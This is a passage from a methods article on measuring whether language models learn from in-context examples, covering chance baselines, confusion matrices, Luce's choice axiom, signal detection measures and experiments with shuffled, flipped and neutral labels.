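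Gemma 7B scored 12 points lower with 11 options. On 300 logic puzzles about who carried what where, all five models showed a statistically significant difference in at least one condition, usually with higher scores on the shorter list. A model that shows no significant difference may still be unable to work out the answers. Llama 3.2 1B showed none on the maths problems, but got only 11.7% right with 5 options, well below the 20% expected from guessing.

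When some wrong options are more tempting than others, the number of options can also seem unimportant. *MMAU-Pro* (2025) compared 3 and 10 options on 177 questions about audio recordings. Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy fell from 51.4% to 37.8%, but Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's fell only from 43.5% to 38.9%. For Qwen with 10 options, the know-or-guess formula predicts 23.7% and the equal-rivals formula predicts 14.6%. Both are far below the actual 38.9%, and luck is very unlikely to explain errors that large on 177 questions. This could happen if the three-option questions already contained the most tempting wrong answers and the other seven options added little. In that case, no formula based on the number of options would give the right baseline, and the model would have to be run on both lists.

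A model that scores near chance and spreads its guesses over the list will almost certainly gain from a shorter list. Llama 3.1 70B scored close to chance on the Sinhala questions and gained 4.4 points when one option was removed, almost as much as the 5 points that a pure guesser would gain. In the bird-call test, going from ten species to four would raise a guesser's score by 15 points. If the zero-shot model gained much less than that, the tester should look for another fault, such as replies that name birds not on the list.

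## Reading the confusion matrix

The baselines so far use only the number of right answers, but the wrong answers are informative too. A tester who has kept the model's replies can tabulate them in a confusion matrix without further testing. The matrix has a row for each right answer and a column for each answer the model gave. Each cell counts how often that combination occurred, and the model's right answers lie on the diagonal.

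Suppose the 200 bird-call descriptions cover only four of the ten listed species, with 50 descriptions each, and the examples always show those four. Without examples, the model answers like this:

| Right species | "Wren" | "Robin" | "Dunnock" | "Siskin" | Six others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wren | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 26 |
| Robin | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 26 |
| Dunnock | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 26 |
| Siskin | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 26 |
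| Total | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 104 |

The diagonal adds up to 24, the familiar 12%. But all four rows are the same, so the model gave the same mix of answers whichever bird the description was about. Nothing here suggests that it can tell the four species apart. It beat the 10% expected from guessing because it named these four species in 96 of its 200 answers, or 48%, while an even guesser would name them 40% of the time. A quarter of 48% is 12%. The two points above chance therefore come from response bias, though a reader who saw only the total could easily take them for a little knowledge of birds. (Real counts would be less tidy. With an average of 6 per cell, anything from 2 to 10 would be ordinary luck.)

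### Deleting the columns for missing answers

The tester can also use the table to predict the score for the run in which the model chooses among four species without examples. The tester deletes the column for the six other species and rescales each row. Every row keeps 24 answers, of which 6 are right, so the predicted score is 25%, or 50 out of 200.

This calculation is the constant-ratio rule, which Clarke proposed in 1957 for speech heard through noise. Under this rule, the ratio between the frequencies of two answers to a given sound stays the same when the listener chooses from a shorter list that still contains both. *Tests of the ratio rule in categorization* (Wills, Reimers and colleagues, 2000) describes Clarke's test, in which listeners identified the syllable they had heard by choosing from a list of six or, in other trials, from only three of the six. Ninety-five percent of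 the probabilities predicted from the longer list were within 0.1 of the observed ones.

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce turned the same idea into a general axiom about choice. If M is a full list of options and M′ a shorter list taken from it, Luce's choice axiom requires that

P(a, M) = P(a, M′) × P(M′, M)

for every option a in the shorter list. P(a, M) is the probability of choosing a from the full list, and P(M′, M) is the probability that a choice from the full list is one of the options in M′. For a wren description, 0.12 = P(wren, M′) × 0.48, which again gives 25%.

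The axiom has two equivalent forms, as long as every option has some chance of being chosen. In one, each option has a fixed strength v, and the probability of choosing it is its share of the total strength on offer:

P(a, M) = v(a) / Σ v(b), summed over the options b in M

The equal-rivals estimate was a special case of this in which every wrong answer has the same strength. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) sets out the other form, in which the odds between two options do not depend on which others are available. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

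Language models can break the rule even though they turn scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) treats softmax as another name for Luce's formula, but the rule holds only if the scores stay fixed. Taking six names out of a prompt changes the text the model reads, which can change the scores of the remaining four.

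The bird-call model scored 27% on the four-species list without examples and 30% with them. The predicted 25% agrees well with the 27%, but this is a weak test of the rule. The prediction is based on only 96 answers, so its standard error is 4.4 points, and a score of 30% would have agreed with it nearly as well.

The prediction also assumes that the model would do as well on the questions it answered with a deleted species as on the others. Suppose the model always gives its favorite answer and the shorter list doesn't change its preferences. Then the 96 answers that already named one of the four remaining species would not change, including the 24 right ones. The increase to 54 right answers would come entirely from the other 104 questions, of which the model would now get 30 right, or 29%. If the model had only narrowly preferred one of the six deleted species to the right one on those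 questions, the improvement could have been much larger, and no one could have predicted that from the table.

### Two tables with 60 right answers

With the four examples, the model gets 60 right. Suppose all its answers now name one of the four species, so that the column for the six others is empty. That is how narrowing looks in a confusion matrix. The 60 right answers could still be distributed in very different ways. In a balanced version, each species has 15:

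| Right species | "Wren" | "Robin" | "Dunnock" | "Siskin" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wren | 15 | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Robin | 11 | 15 | 12 | 12 |
| Dunnock | 12 | 11 | 15 | 12 |
| Siskin | 12 | 12 | 11 | 15 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

In a wren-heavy version, the model answers "wren" most of the time:

| Right species | "Wren" | "Robin" | "Dunnock" | "Siskin" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wren | 42 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
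| Robin | 38 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Dunnock | 38 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Siskin | 38 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 156 | 15 | 15 | 14 |

In the wren-heavy table, the model answered "wren" for 84% of the descriptions of wrens, but the rest of the column shows that it also gave that answer for 76% of the descriptions of other birds. Someone who looked only at the accuracy for each species might wrongly conclude that the example had taught the model to recognise wrens.

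Signal detection theory separates the two things at work here. For one answer, such as "wren", the hit rate H is the share of wren descriptions that get it, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of other descriptions that get it. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the model distinguishes wrens from other birds and is 0 if it answers "wren" equally often for both. The criterion, c, measures response bias, and a lower value means the model answers "wren" more readily.

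| For the answer "wren" | Balanced | Wren-heavy |
|---|---|---|
| Times given | 50 | 156 |
| Hit rate | 30% | 84% |
| False-alarm rate | 23% | 76% |
| d′ | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| c | 0.63 | −0.85 |

The criteria are far apart, but the sensitivities are close to each other and to zero. Each d′ has a standard error of more than 0.2, so neither table shows clearly that the model can recognise a wren. (A guesser who uses four answers equally often has a criterion of 0.67, so the balanced model has almost no bias for or against "wren".)

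Because the answer key is balanced, response bias does not explain why either table has 10 more right answers than the 50 expected from guessing. The 10 extra answers are slightly better evidence of discrimination in the wren-heavy table, because a guesser with that table's response bias has less variable scores than an even guesser. It would get 60 or more right about 1.5% of the time, compared with 6% for an even guesser.

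The bias would matter a great deal if the answer key had a different share of wrens. If 80% of the descriptions were of wrens, the wren-heavy model would score about 70% and the balanced one 30%. If none were, the wren-heavy model would score 12%.

*Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student--AI Dialogues* (2026) includes confusion matrices for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which read conversations and sorted students into "sensing" and "intuitive" learners, with solved examples in the prompt. GPT-4o classified 112 of 114 sensing learners correctly and none of the 39 intuitive ones. Gemini classified 108 sensing learners and 4 intuitive ones correctly. Both models got 112 of 153 right, or 73%, which is slightly worse than calling everyone a sensing learner. The solved examples had strengthened both models' bias toward "sensing". When the categories were active and reflective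 learners, the examples reversed GPT-4o's preference.

Rates of exactly 0% or 100% make d′ infinite. The usual remedy is a log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) also applies it. The corrected d′ is about −0.2 for GPT-4o and 0.4 for Gemini. With only 39 intuitive learners, neither value is clearly different from zero.

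Simpler measures can summarise tables with many labels. *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), a test of labelling Bengali social media posts, divides the number of times a model gives a label by the number of times people gave it. The models labelled posts as sarcastic a quarter as often as people did. For "wren" in the wren-heavy table, the ratio is 156/50, or 3.1. *Beyond Performance* (2024) divides the standard deviation of the accuracies for each label by the overall accuracy, which gives 0 for the balanced table and 1.04 for the wren-heavy one. Both measures help spot a bias, but neither measures discrimination.

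Separating d′ from c is useful only if a change in bias leaves d′ roughly unchanged. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this by deliberately shifting the response bias of language models. In the 14 comparisons where no condition had reached its limit, the criterion c changed reliably every time, while d′ changed reliably in three. Across all 14, d′ changed by 0.10 on average. A small change in d′ between two prompts is therefore weak evidence of learning, even in a large test.

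### When the example's label shifts the answers

A model can favor one label, as in the wren-heavy table, even when each prompt shows every species once. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) found models that gave the same label regardless of the question, although the examples were strictly balanced. Earlier work that it cites found that models tend to give the label in the most recent example and labels that are common words.

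A single example shows the model only one label, so it is a good way to test how much a label alone affects the answers. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, tested five small models on natural language inference, the task of deciding how one sentence relates to another. In the MNLI dataset, the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral), and the three labels are equally common. The researchers gave the models one solved example with a known label, repeated this with ten different draws of the example, and pooled the answers.

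They then measured how far the model's label frequencies were from the true ones, using the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ × Σ |qⱼ − pⱼ|

As before, qⱼ and pⱼ are the shares of the model's answers and of the right answers that are j. The distance is the smallest share of answers that would have to change for the frequencies to match, so accuracy can never exceed 1 − TVD. It is 0 for the balanced bird-call table and 0.53 for the wren-heavy one. For MNLI the distances were:

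| Model | No example | Entailment example | Contradiction example | Neutral example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.260 | 0.278 | 0.320 | 0.607 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.236 | 0.139 | 0.242 | 0.224 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.014 | 0.062 | 0.074 | 0.122 |

(The paper lists the Llama 3.1 row under another dataset, QNLI. But QNLI has only two labels and the row covers three kinds of example, so the names of the two Llama 3.1 rows are probably swapped.)

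With three equally common labels, a distance of 0.607 means the model gave one label about 94% of the time. Llama 3.2 had this distance after a neutral example, so it could not have scored above 39%, however well it understood the sentences. A tester still needs the column totals to find out which label the model favored. Phi-4-mini gave only one label on MNLI after a single example, yet with 15 examples it did much better than with none. Mistral 7B was the exception, because the example's label had no significant effect on it in any of the three datasets.

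Most models did best after an entailment example, and Dikaios and colleagues suggest that such examples may carry more useful information. For Llama 3.1 on QNLI, reduced bias seems to explain more of the gain. With an entailment example, the distance fell from 0.141 to 0.007 and the F1 score rose from 0.771 to 0.822. These figures imply that accuracy rose from about 77.6% to 82.3%. Removing the model's preference for one label without changing d′ would have raised accuracy to 80.6%, nearly two thirds of the gain. This estimate is rough because the pooled distance can hide opposite biases in the ten draws. The explanation also doesn't fit every case, since Llama 3.2 improved on MNLI after an entailment example even though its distance rose slightly.

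### Testing whether the odds stay fixed

In a 1960 review of Luce's book, the economist Gerard Debreu gave a serious counterexample to the constant-ratio rule. Adding a near-duplicate of one option should mostly take choices from that option, but under the rule it takes them from all the options in proportion to their shares. If a list of birds has both "wren" and "Eurasian wren", deleting one should mainly increase choices of the other and hardly affect "siskin". The same problem arises, to a lesser degree, when the tester deletes a species that only sounds like one of the four.

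Experiments with people give the rule mixed support. Wills and colleagues criticise Clarke's test because it did not compare the rule with any alternative. An error of up to 0.1 is also large when a tester cares about 3 points. In their experiments, Wills and colleagues taught people three categories of symbol patterns, then had them sort new patterns with either all three answers or only two available. The results contradicted the rule if the evidence for a category depends only on how many of its symbols a pattern contains. *Modeling the Effects of Choice-Set Size* (2004) found that people identifying letters and words gain less from a shorter list than Luce's formula predicts, but more than they would if the shorter list only improved their guesses.

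*Measuring the Machine* (2026) illustrates the problem in language models with a survey question about how important family is. A model might give "very important" 84% and "not very important" 7%. Removing the rarely chosen "not at all important" might change those figures to 75% and 15%, which lowers the odds between them from 12:1 to 5:1.

The most careful test so far is by Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*. They studied Jev, a commercial model that reads a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each. They fixed their hypotheses, questions and analysis in advance and then made 299,463 calls, mostly about classifying customer requests. For each text they offered the right label and its strongest wrong rival, then added a third option and measured the change in

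L = ln(P(right) / P(rival))

This quantity is measured in nats. A shift of 1 nat multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7, and one of 0.2 nats multiplies them by 1.22. If the rule held, the shift would be zero. Jev gives slightly different replies to identical calls, so the researchers repeated each set of options and subtracted the variation between repeats.

Every kind of added option changed the odds between the original two. The root-mean-square shift, which ignores direction, was 0.20 to 0.23 nats for an option from an unrelated subject, even though that option got at most 0.1% of the probability. The shift was 0.24 to 0.32 nats for an option similar to one of the original two and 0.43 to 0.52 nats for a paraphrase of the rival. It also grew with the length of the list when the added options were unrelated, from 0.26 nats for 4 options to 0.68 for 32 and about 1 for 255. These figures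 come from the texts, about a quarter of the total, on which both original labels got at least 5% of the probability.

The paraphrase also directly tested Debreu's objection. Luce's formula predicted that the right label's share would fall from 66% to about 49%, but it fell only to 64%. The paraphrase took almost all of its share from the original wording, as Debreu would have expected.

Results from two other models make it fairly clear that the shifts come from having the whole list of options in the prompt. Kev-4B scores each option separately before converting the scores to probabilities, and its odds moved by only 0.01 to 0.03 nats. A small Qwen model that had the whole list in its prompt moved by 0.70 to 1.10 nats when one option was added. The bird-call model also has the list in its prompt, so Jev's figures may be too low for it.

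*Rigel-Ladon*, by Khan and colleagues, found the same failure in Laya. The researchers kept one wrong option fixed as the rival and added the others one at a time. Each doubling of the list shifted the raw scores in favour of the right answer, by 0.24 to 0.54 nats for the released version and 0.80 to 2.07 nats for a version they had trained further. The further-trained version divides its scores by 5 before converting them to probabilities, so its log-odds shifted by only 0.16 to 0.41 nats per doubling.

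Khan and colleagues also had Laya compare the right answer with each rival, one at a time, and counted a question as right if the right answer won every comparison. This method predicted accuracy on the full list to within 4.7 points. The same comparisons predicted the measured probability of the right answer much less accurately, with average errors of 9 to 23 points. A predicted probability can be far off without changing which answer ranks first.

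### How far a predicted baseline could be off

To see what such shifts could do to the bird-call prediction, suppose that shortening the list moves the odds of the right species against each of the other three by the same amount on every question:

| Shift | Odds multiplied or divided by | A predicted 25% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 nats | 1.11 | 23.2% or 26.9% |
| 0.20 nats | 1.22 | 21.4% or 28.9% |
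| 0.52 nats | 1.68 | 16.5% or 35.9% |
| 1 nat | 2.72 | 10.9% or 47.5% |

A consistent shift of 0.20 nats would cause an error of about 4 points, which is more than the 3-point gap between the measured baseline and the few-shot score. A shift of 0.52 nats could cause an error of 11 points, enough to hide any learning in the bird-call test or to make it look as if learning occurred when it didn't.

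These are worst cases, because real shifts go both ways and partly cancel. When Rajput and colleagues kept the sign of each shift in the average,
adding one option produced an average shift of at most 0.10 nats if the option came last in the list and 0.18 if it came first, excluding paraphrases. With shifts of that size, the bird-call prediction would be off by 2 to 4 points. A model that cannot tell the four species apart cannot shift towards the right one in particular, so with 50 descriptions of each, it would still average 25% however much its odds moved.

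Jev's overall accuracy stayed between 85% and 86% when one option was added, but Jev gave most of its answers with high confidence, and a small shift cannot change those. Among the texts where both labels were in contention, an added option that was not a paraphrase changed the top answer 14% to 16% of the time. For a model near chance, the labels are in contention on almost every question. If such a model's few-shot score is within about 4 points of a baseline predicted from the confusion matrix, the tester should run the test with the shorter list of options before deciding whether the model learned anything.

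## Changing the examples to test for learning

When the prompt lists only the four species used in the examples, the bird-call model gets 54 of the 200 descriptions right without examples and 60 with them. The six extra correct answers could come from the way the examples match descriptions to species, or from luck. A tester can look for an effect of this matching by changing the examples and running the test again.

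Suppose one example pairs "a thin rising whistle, three times, then a dry rattle" with "wren". The usual alterations would change it like this:

| Alteration | What happens to the wren example |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The same description gets "siskin", a name from another example in the prompt |
| Random labels | The same description gets a name drawn by lot, which another example may also get |
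| Bare list | The name "wren" stays and the description goes |
| Another task | "Wren" follows an unrelated sentence, such as one from a news story |
| Flipped labels | Every wren becomes a "siskin", every siskin a "robin", and so on by a fixed rule |
| Neutral names | Every wren becomes "Class 3" |

### Breaking the link between question and answer

Shuffling the names among the examples changes the prompt least. The four descriptions and four names are the same, so the effective answer set and its coverage don't change, and a guesser still averages 50 right answers. If the model's score falls, it was using the names attached to the descriptions. A clear rise would suggest that the original pairings had been misleading it, perhaps because many test descriptions sounded more like the example of a wrong species than the example of the right one.

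If the score stays the same, the model probably made little use of the link, but it might still be able to learn from one. A model that already knows the task can ignore wrong labels, just as an expert on birds would score 100% with either set of examples.

A fall in score with shuffled labels is also easy to misread, because wrong labels can do harm even when correct ones don't help. For example, a model might get 54 questions right without examples, 54 with correct examples and 40 with shuffled ones. The labels clearly affect its answers, but the correct examples haven't improved its score. The tester therefore needs all three scores.

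A random shuffle of four names leaves one of them in its original place on average. Only 9 of the 24 possible orders move all four, and the tester should use one of those.

Random labels serve the same purpose but can change the answer set when there are few examples. If the tester draws four labels from all ten species, the right one is missing from 66% of the prompts. The score of a guesser who copies a label from the examples then falls from 25% to 10%, so even a drop from 60 right answers to 20 could happen without any loss of learning. If the tester draws from the prompt's own four species instead, the guesser stays at 25%, but the right name is still missing from 32% of the prompts. Random labels are also sometimes correct, as half of them are in a test with two labels.

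Replacing the examples with a bare list of labels tests whether the names alone can produce the gain. If the score is as high with the list as with full examples, the descriptions added nothing. A lower score is harder to interpret, because the list also removes the pattern of a question followed by an answer. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, labels without questions did about as well as no examples, or worse. Yet labels in the right layout were nearly enough for MetaICL, a small model with extra training on few-shot prompts. In classification, it kept 95% of the gain from real examples when random sentences were paired with random labels.

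The last alteration of this kind, using examples from another task with the same labels, is similar to using those random sentences. If the score stays the same, the original questions in the examples contributed little. If it falls, the model may have lost the link between questions and labels, or it may do better after reading text of the right kind. Unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups tested, compared with prompts that kept the original questions. Both sets of prompts had random labels, so losing the link cannot explain that drop. A rise with unrelated sentences or a bare list would mean that the original questions had been distracting the model.

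### Keeping the link and changing the names

With flipped labels, the examples still contain a learnable rule, but it contradicts what the names normally mean. The tester marks the answers against the flipped key. A score above chance is strong evidence of learning from the examples, since a model's training would give it no reason to call a wren a siskin. A score below chance means that the model relied more on its earlier knowledge than on the examples. It doesn't show that the model is unable to learn, and treating the odd labels as mistakes may be sensible.

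When each label has several examples, shuffling gives descriptions of the same species conflicting names, while flipping gives them all the same wrong name. In the bird-call prompt, each species has only one example, so shuffling and flipping produce identical prompts and differ only in how the tester marks the replies.

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, scored replies in both ways. They gave language models up to 40 examples from 14 text-classification datasets. With 40 examples, flipped labels lowered the average accuracy of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, by 28 percentage points, from about 65% to 37%. Random labels lowered it by 15 points, and an even mix of correct and flipped labels lowered it by 12.

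GPT-J was evidently following the flipped rule at least some of the time. In the datasets with more than two labels, it gave the specific wrong label that the rule required about twice as often after 40 examples as at the start. The drop in accuracy alone would not show this, because a model answering at random could lose as much accuracy.

When Halawi and colleagues skipped all of GPT-J's layers after the 16th, its accuracy with flipped labels in the examples rose from 37% to 48%, while its accuracy with correct labels fell by less than 2 points. Apparently, the earlier layers had partly computed the right answers despite the flipped labels, and the later layers replaced them with labels copied from the examples.

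Neutral names remove the conflict. If the tester calls the four species Class 1 to Class 4, assigns the numbers at random for each question and lists those four names as the options, no knowledge of bird names can help. Without examples every model would average 25%, however much it knows about birds. A score clearly above 25% must then come from the examples. (The options have to change along with the examples, or the model may answer with a label that is not on the list, as happened with Liu's nonsense words.)

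If the score is the same with neutral names as with real ones, the names contributed little. If it is higher with neutral names, the usual meaning of the real ones was lowering the score. If it is lower, either the model had been relying on the real names or it handles the unfamiliar format badly, and even a score at chance is consistent with both explanations.

### The dispute over random labels

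The debate about whether models learn from examples grew largely out of *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. The study tested six language models, each with two methods of scoring answers, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, normally with 16 examples per prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

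Half the random labels in a two-label test are correct, which might explain a small loss in accuracy, so the researchers also tried examples with only wrong labels. In classification, MetaICL kept 92% of its gain from correct examples. In multiple choice, it kept all of its gain and GPT-J kept 97%. GPT-J lost nearly 10 points in classification but still did better than without examples.

The study concludes that the examples mostly show which labels are possible, what the questions look like and how to lay out an answer. It finds that these models do not learn new tasks from a prompt if learning strictly means picking up the link between questions and labels, but that they do if learning also includes adapting to the labels and the format. Long and colleagues later measured large gains from label space and format, which fits well with this conclusion.

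The evidence does not fully support the strict conclusion. Tasks such as telling positive reviews from negative ones were familiar to the models from their training, so they had little need to learn the link between text and label from 16 examples. Several set-ups also scored close to guessing on many datasets even with correct labels, so wrong labels could not lower their scores much. Some losses were also much larger than the average, such as GPT-J's drop of nearly 14 points on a set of financial news sentences.

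Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated the experiment with larger models and as many examples as would fit in the prompt. They measured both accuracy and the probability the model gave to the right label. The probability of an answer can fall a lot without changing which answer the model gives, so probabilities can show an effect that accuracy doesn't.

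When correctly labelled examples had brought a model above guessing, random labels almost always lowered these probabilities. For LLaMa-2-70B, the largest model in the main comparison, the average log probability of the right label fell on all nine tasks, by 0.04 on a paraphrase test to 0.80 on news topics. A fall of 0.80 cuts the typical probability by more than half. Accuracy changed less consistently. For example, only one of the four Falcon models lost much accuracy on film reviews.

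Kossen and colleagues suggest three reasons why the earlier study found so little. It relied on accuracy. It usually stopped at 16 examples, though the damage from random labels grows as the prompt gets longer. Only one of its models had more than 20 billion parameters, and random labels affect larger models more. These are good reasons, but lower confidence after random labels is weak evidence of learning, because a model that detects that the labels are random should be less certain about the next one.

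Their test with a new task is more convincing. Two of the researchers took private messages they had sent each other, and the models had to tell who had written each one. The messages could not have been in the training data, and there were always two possible answers. All but one of the models did better than guessing, and within the LLaMa-2 family the larger models did better. The models may have had some general skill at comparing writing styles, but they could only have learned from the examples which style belonged to whom.

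Large models followed flipped labels well enough to beat guessing, but they were less certain than with normal labels, and their certainty stopped improving as more examples were added. Telling them about the flip helped when there were few examples but not when there were many. When the labels were just A and B, the models learned either assignment equally easily, faster than they learned flipped labels but more slowly than normal ones.

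The order of the examples also mattered. Given equal numbers of normal and flipped examples, the models tended to follow whichever rule came last. A tester who alters only some of the examples should therefore vary where the altered ones appear.

Together, the two studies suggest that models can learn a link from examples but often don't need to. The models are all very weak by present standards, so the sizes of the effects are mainly of historical interest.

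### When wrong labels do harm

A later experiment with birds shows why a drop after random labels needs a further control. Hong, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Fine-Grained Image Zero-shot Classification with Multimodal LLMs*, asked three models to tell apart three similar species of cuckoo, and did the same with orioles and vireos. In one condition the prompt included example photographs with random labels. In another it included photographs without labels and said only that they showed distinct types. Averaged over the three tests, where guessing gives 33.3%, the scores were:

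| Model | No examples | Photographs without labels | Photographs with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 51.0% | 50.8% | 41.2% |
| GPT-4o | 70.5% | 58.1% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 52.5% | 52.8% | 42.4% |

For Gemini and Qwen, the random labels seem to have caused nearly all of the drop. GPT-4o lost about 12 points from the photographs alone and only 5 or 6 more when the photographs had random labels. A tester who saw only the outer columns would attribute the whole 18-point drop to the labels. Scores varied a lot between samples, so the split for GPT-4o is approximate.

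Hong and colleagues were looking for ways to use unlabeled photographs, so they did not compare these scores with scores from correctly labeled examples. Their results show that wrong labels can lower the scores of fairly capable models by 10 points or more, but not how much correct labels would have helped.

### Learning formal rules from up to 100 examples

Models have less prior knowledge to use on tasks built from artificial symbols. de Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 on nine such tasks, with 0 to 100 examples. Eight of the tasks had only two possible answers, 0 and 1. In one, the model had to decide whether a string of binary digits contained an even number of zeros, and in another, whether a longer string contained the sequence "abcabb". The test sets were balanced, so guessing would score 50%. A model that had learned the rule perfectly would score 95%,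 because 5% of the labels were deliberately wrong.

The best evidence of learning comes from prompts with random words in place of instructions but correct examples. With 100 examples, the models averaged 80% on counting zeros, as high as with any proper prompt. With 50 examples, they averaged 92% on finding "abcabb", compared with 94% for the best proper prompt. The instructions contained no information, and there were only two possible answers, so the examples must have supplied the information the models needed to reach those scores.

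Results on other tasks were much worse. With the best prompt, the models averaged 61% at recognising a reversed sequence and 63% at checking a route through a maze. Counting zeros and checking a maze both belong to the simplest class of formal problems, yet success at one did not guarantee success at the other. Scores usually peaked with 50 or 100 examples, so a test with four or five could easily miss what a model can learn.

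de Wynter also tested whether what the models had learned carried over to inputs unlike the examples. In the "abcabb" task, for instance, the average length of the test strings rose from 40 characters to 179. Accuracy tended to fall as the test inputs moved further from the examples, though for most kinds of prompt the decline was slight. It was nearly three times as steep when the examples included step-by-step reasoning. The paper concludes that the models pick up regularities in the prompt and that this is a fragile way of learning.

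Another change to the examples suggests that the models often used them less than their best scores imply. GPT-4o received examples that all had the same label, so it could not compare examples with different labels. When the prompt described the task, it averaged 63%, the same as with ordinary examples. Without a description, it averaged 48% with one label and 47% with both. But these averages combine results for every number of examples tested and count unreadable replies as wrong, which could hide real learning in the longest prompts.

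Two other conditions in the paper have confusing names. The "shuffled" examples were reordered but kept their correct labels. The "random labels" condition also randomised the test's answer key, so no model could have learned anything in it. That condition is useful for checking that the scoring is fair, but not for testing whether a model depends on correct examples.

### The same five names with and without examples

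*Decompose, Compare, and Decide* (Wang, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) compared real and neutral class names on 12 image datasets. In each round, a program drew five classes and asked the model which of them a new image belonged to. The prompt contained no examples, one image of each class labeled with its real name, or the same images labeled Class 1 to Class 5. Chance was 20% in every condition.

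The prompt without examples lists the same five names as the prompt with named examples, so it already serves as a reduced-choice baseline. Adding the examples can't raise a guesser's score by narrowing the choice, as it could if the model without examples had to choose from every class in the dataset.

Six of the datasets were standard ones, covering subjects such as birds, dogs and aircraft. The other six were less usual: Lego bricks, industrial parts, yoga poses, Egyptian hieroglyphs, flying insects and Arabic sign language. The average accuracies were:

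| Model and datasets | No examples | Named classes | Neutral names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B, standard | 95.1% | 84.9% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, unusual | 57.0% | 76.9% | 26.6% |
| InternVL3 8B, standard | 90.7% | 72.2% | 23.5% |
| InternVL3 8B, unusual | 50.8% | 49.5% | 23.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, standard | 92.2% | 76.0% | 42.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, unusual | 47.9% | 64.5% | 60.4% |

The three models could already name most of the images in the standard datasets, and examples made all three models worse. Much of this loss seems to come from response bias. On three of those datasets, InternVL3's average fell from 94.1% to 82.0% with examples, but recovered to 93.5% after a correction that subtracts the score each option gets when the test image is missing.

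On the unusual datasets, named examples raised Qwen3-VL's score by 20 points and Qwen2.5-VL's by 17. The clearest case is sign language, where Qwen2.5-VL scored 20.7% without examples, which is chance. It scored 59.3% with one named example of each sign, and 68.8% when the names were replaced with neutral ones such as Class 1. Knowing the Arabic alphabet could not have helped it choose between Class 1 and Class 5, so it must have used the link between the example images and their labels. InternVL3 stayed within 2 points of chance on the same dataset in all three conditions.

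Qwen3-VL can match a new image to an example much better than its fall to between 26% and 29% with neutral names suggests. When Wang and colleagues put the test image before the examples instead of after them, the model's average with neutral names on yoga, hieroglyphs and sign language rose from 26.1% to 67.8%. The prompt held the same images and labels, so the usual order must have hidden most of the model's ability. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to heavy reliance on the meaning of class names, but this result shows that such reliance is at most part of the explanation.

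Model size also mattered. On six of the datasets, with neutral names in the usual order, Qwen3-VL averaged 80.4% with 32 billion parameters and 28.7% with 2 billion. The DeCoDe method raised the 8-billion-parameter version's average with neutral names from 27.8% to 78.9% over all 12 datasets. It shows the model the test image with one example at a time, asks whether the two images belong to the same class, and picks the class for which "Yes" scores highest.

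More examples didn't always help either. On Lego bricks, industrial parts and yoga poses, Qwen3-VL averaged 73.9% with one named example per class but 50.2% with five. A low score with just one layout or number of examples is therefore poor evidence that a model cannot learn the task.

A language model could score well with neutral names just by picking the example image most similar to the test image. SigLIP, a model that can compare images with text or with other images, scored 85.1% on the standard datasets and 72.6% on the unusual ones this way. Such matching would count as learning here but would not help with a class that has no example in the prompt.

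### Which change to try first on the bird calls

The bird-call tester should start by shuffling the names among the four examples in each prompt so that every name moves to a different example, while keeping the same four species on the list. This is the smallest change available, and it leaves the guessing baseline at 25%. The main objection to shuffled labels is that a model that knows the task can ignore them. That matters less here because this model got only 54 of 200 answers right with four species listed, so it has little knowledge to rely on.

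The tester should mark each reply twice, once against the true species and once against the name now attached to the example of that species. If the right answer is "wren" and the wren example now says "siskin", both "wren" and "siskin" are informative. Three simple kinds of behavior would lead to these average counts, if the remaining answers are spread evenly:

| What the model does | True name | Shuffled name | Other two names |
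|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses among the four | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Ignores the examples and uses what it knows about birds | 54 | 49 | 97 |
| Finds the right example as often as 60 times in 200 and copies its label | 47 | 60 | 93 |

If the model chooses the shuffled name clearly more often than the true one, it is using the link in the examples. If it still chooses the true name more often, its right answers probably come from what it already knew.

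The expected counts are close together, and chance would typically move each of the first two by about 6, so a single run may well be inconclusive. Running all nine orders that move every name would reduce the noise from any one order, but every run would still use the same 200 descriptions, so adding new descriptions would help more.

Neutral names are a good next step if the shuffled run suggests that the model follows its examples. The tester should try them with the test description before the examples and then with it after them, since a score near 25% in only one position would be stronger evidence about the layout than about learning.

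## Comparing conditions question by question

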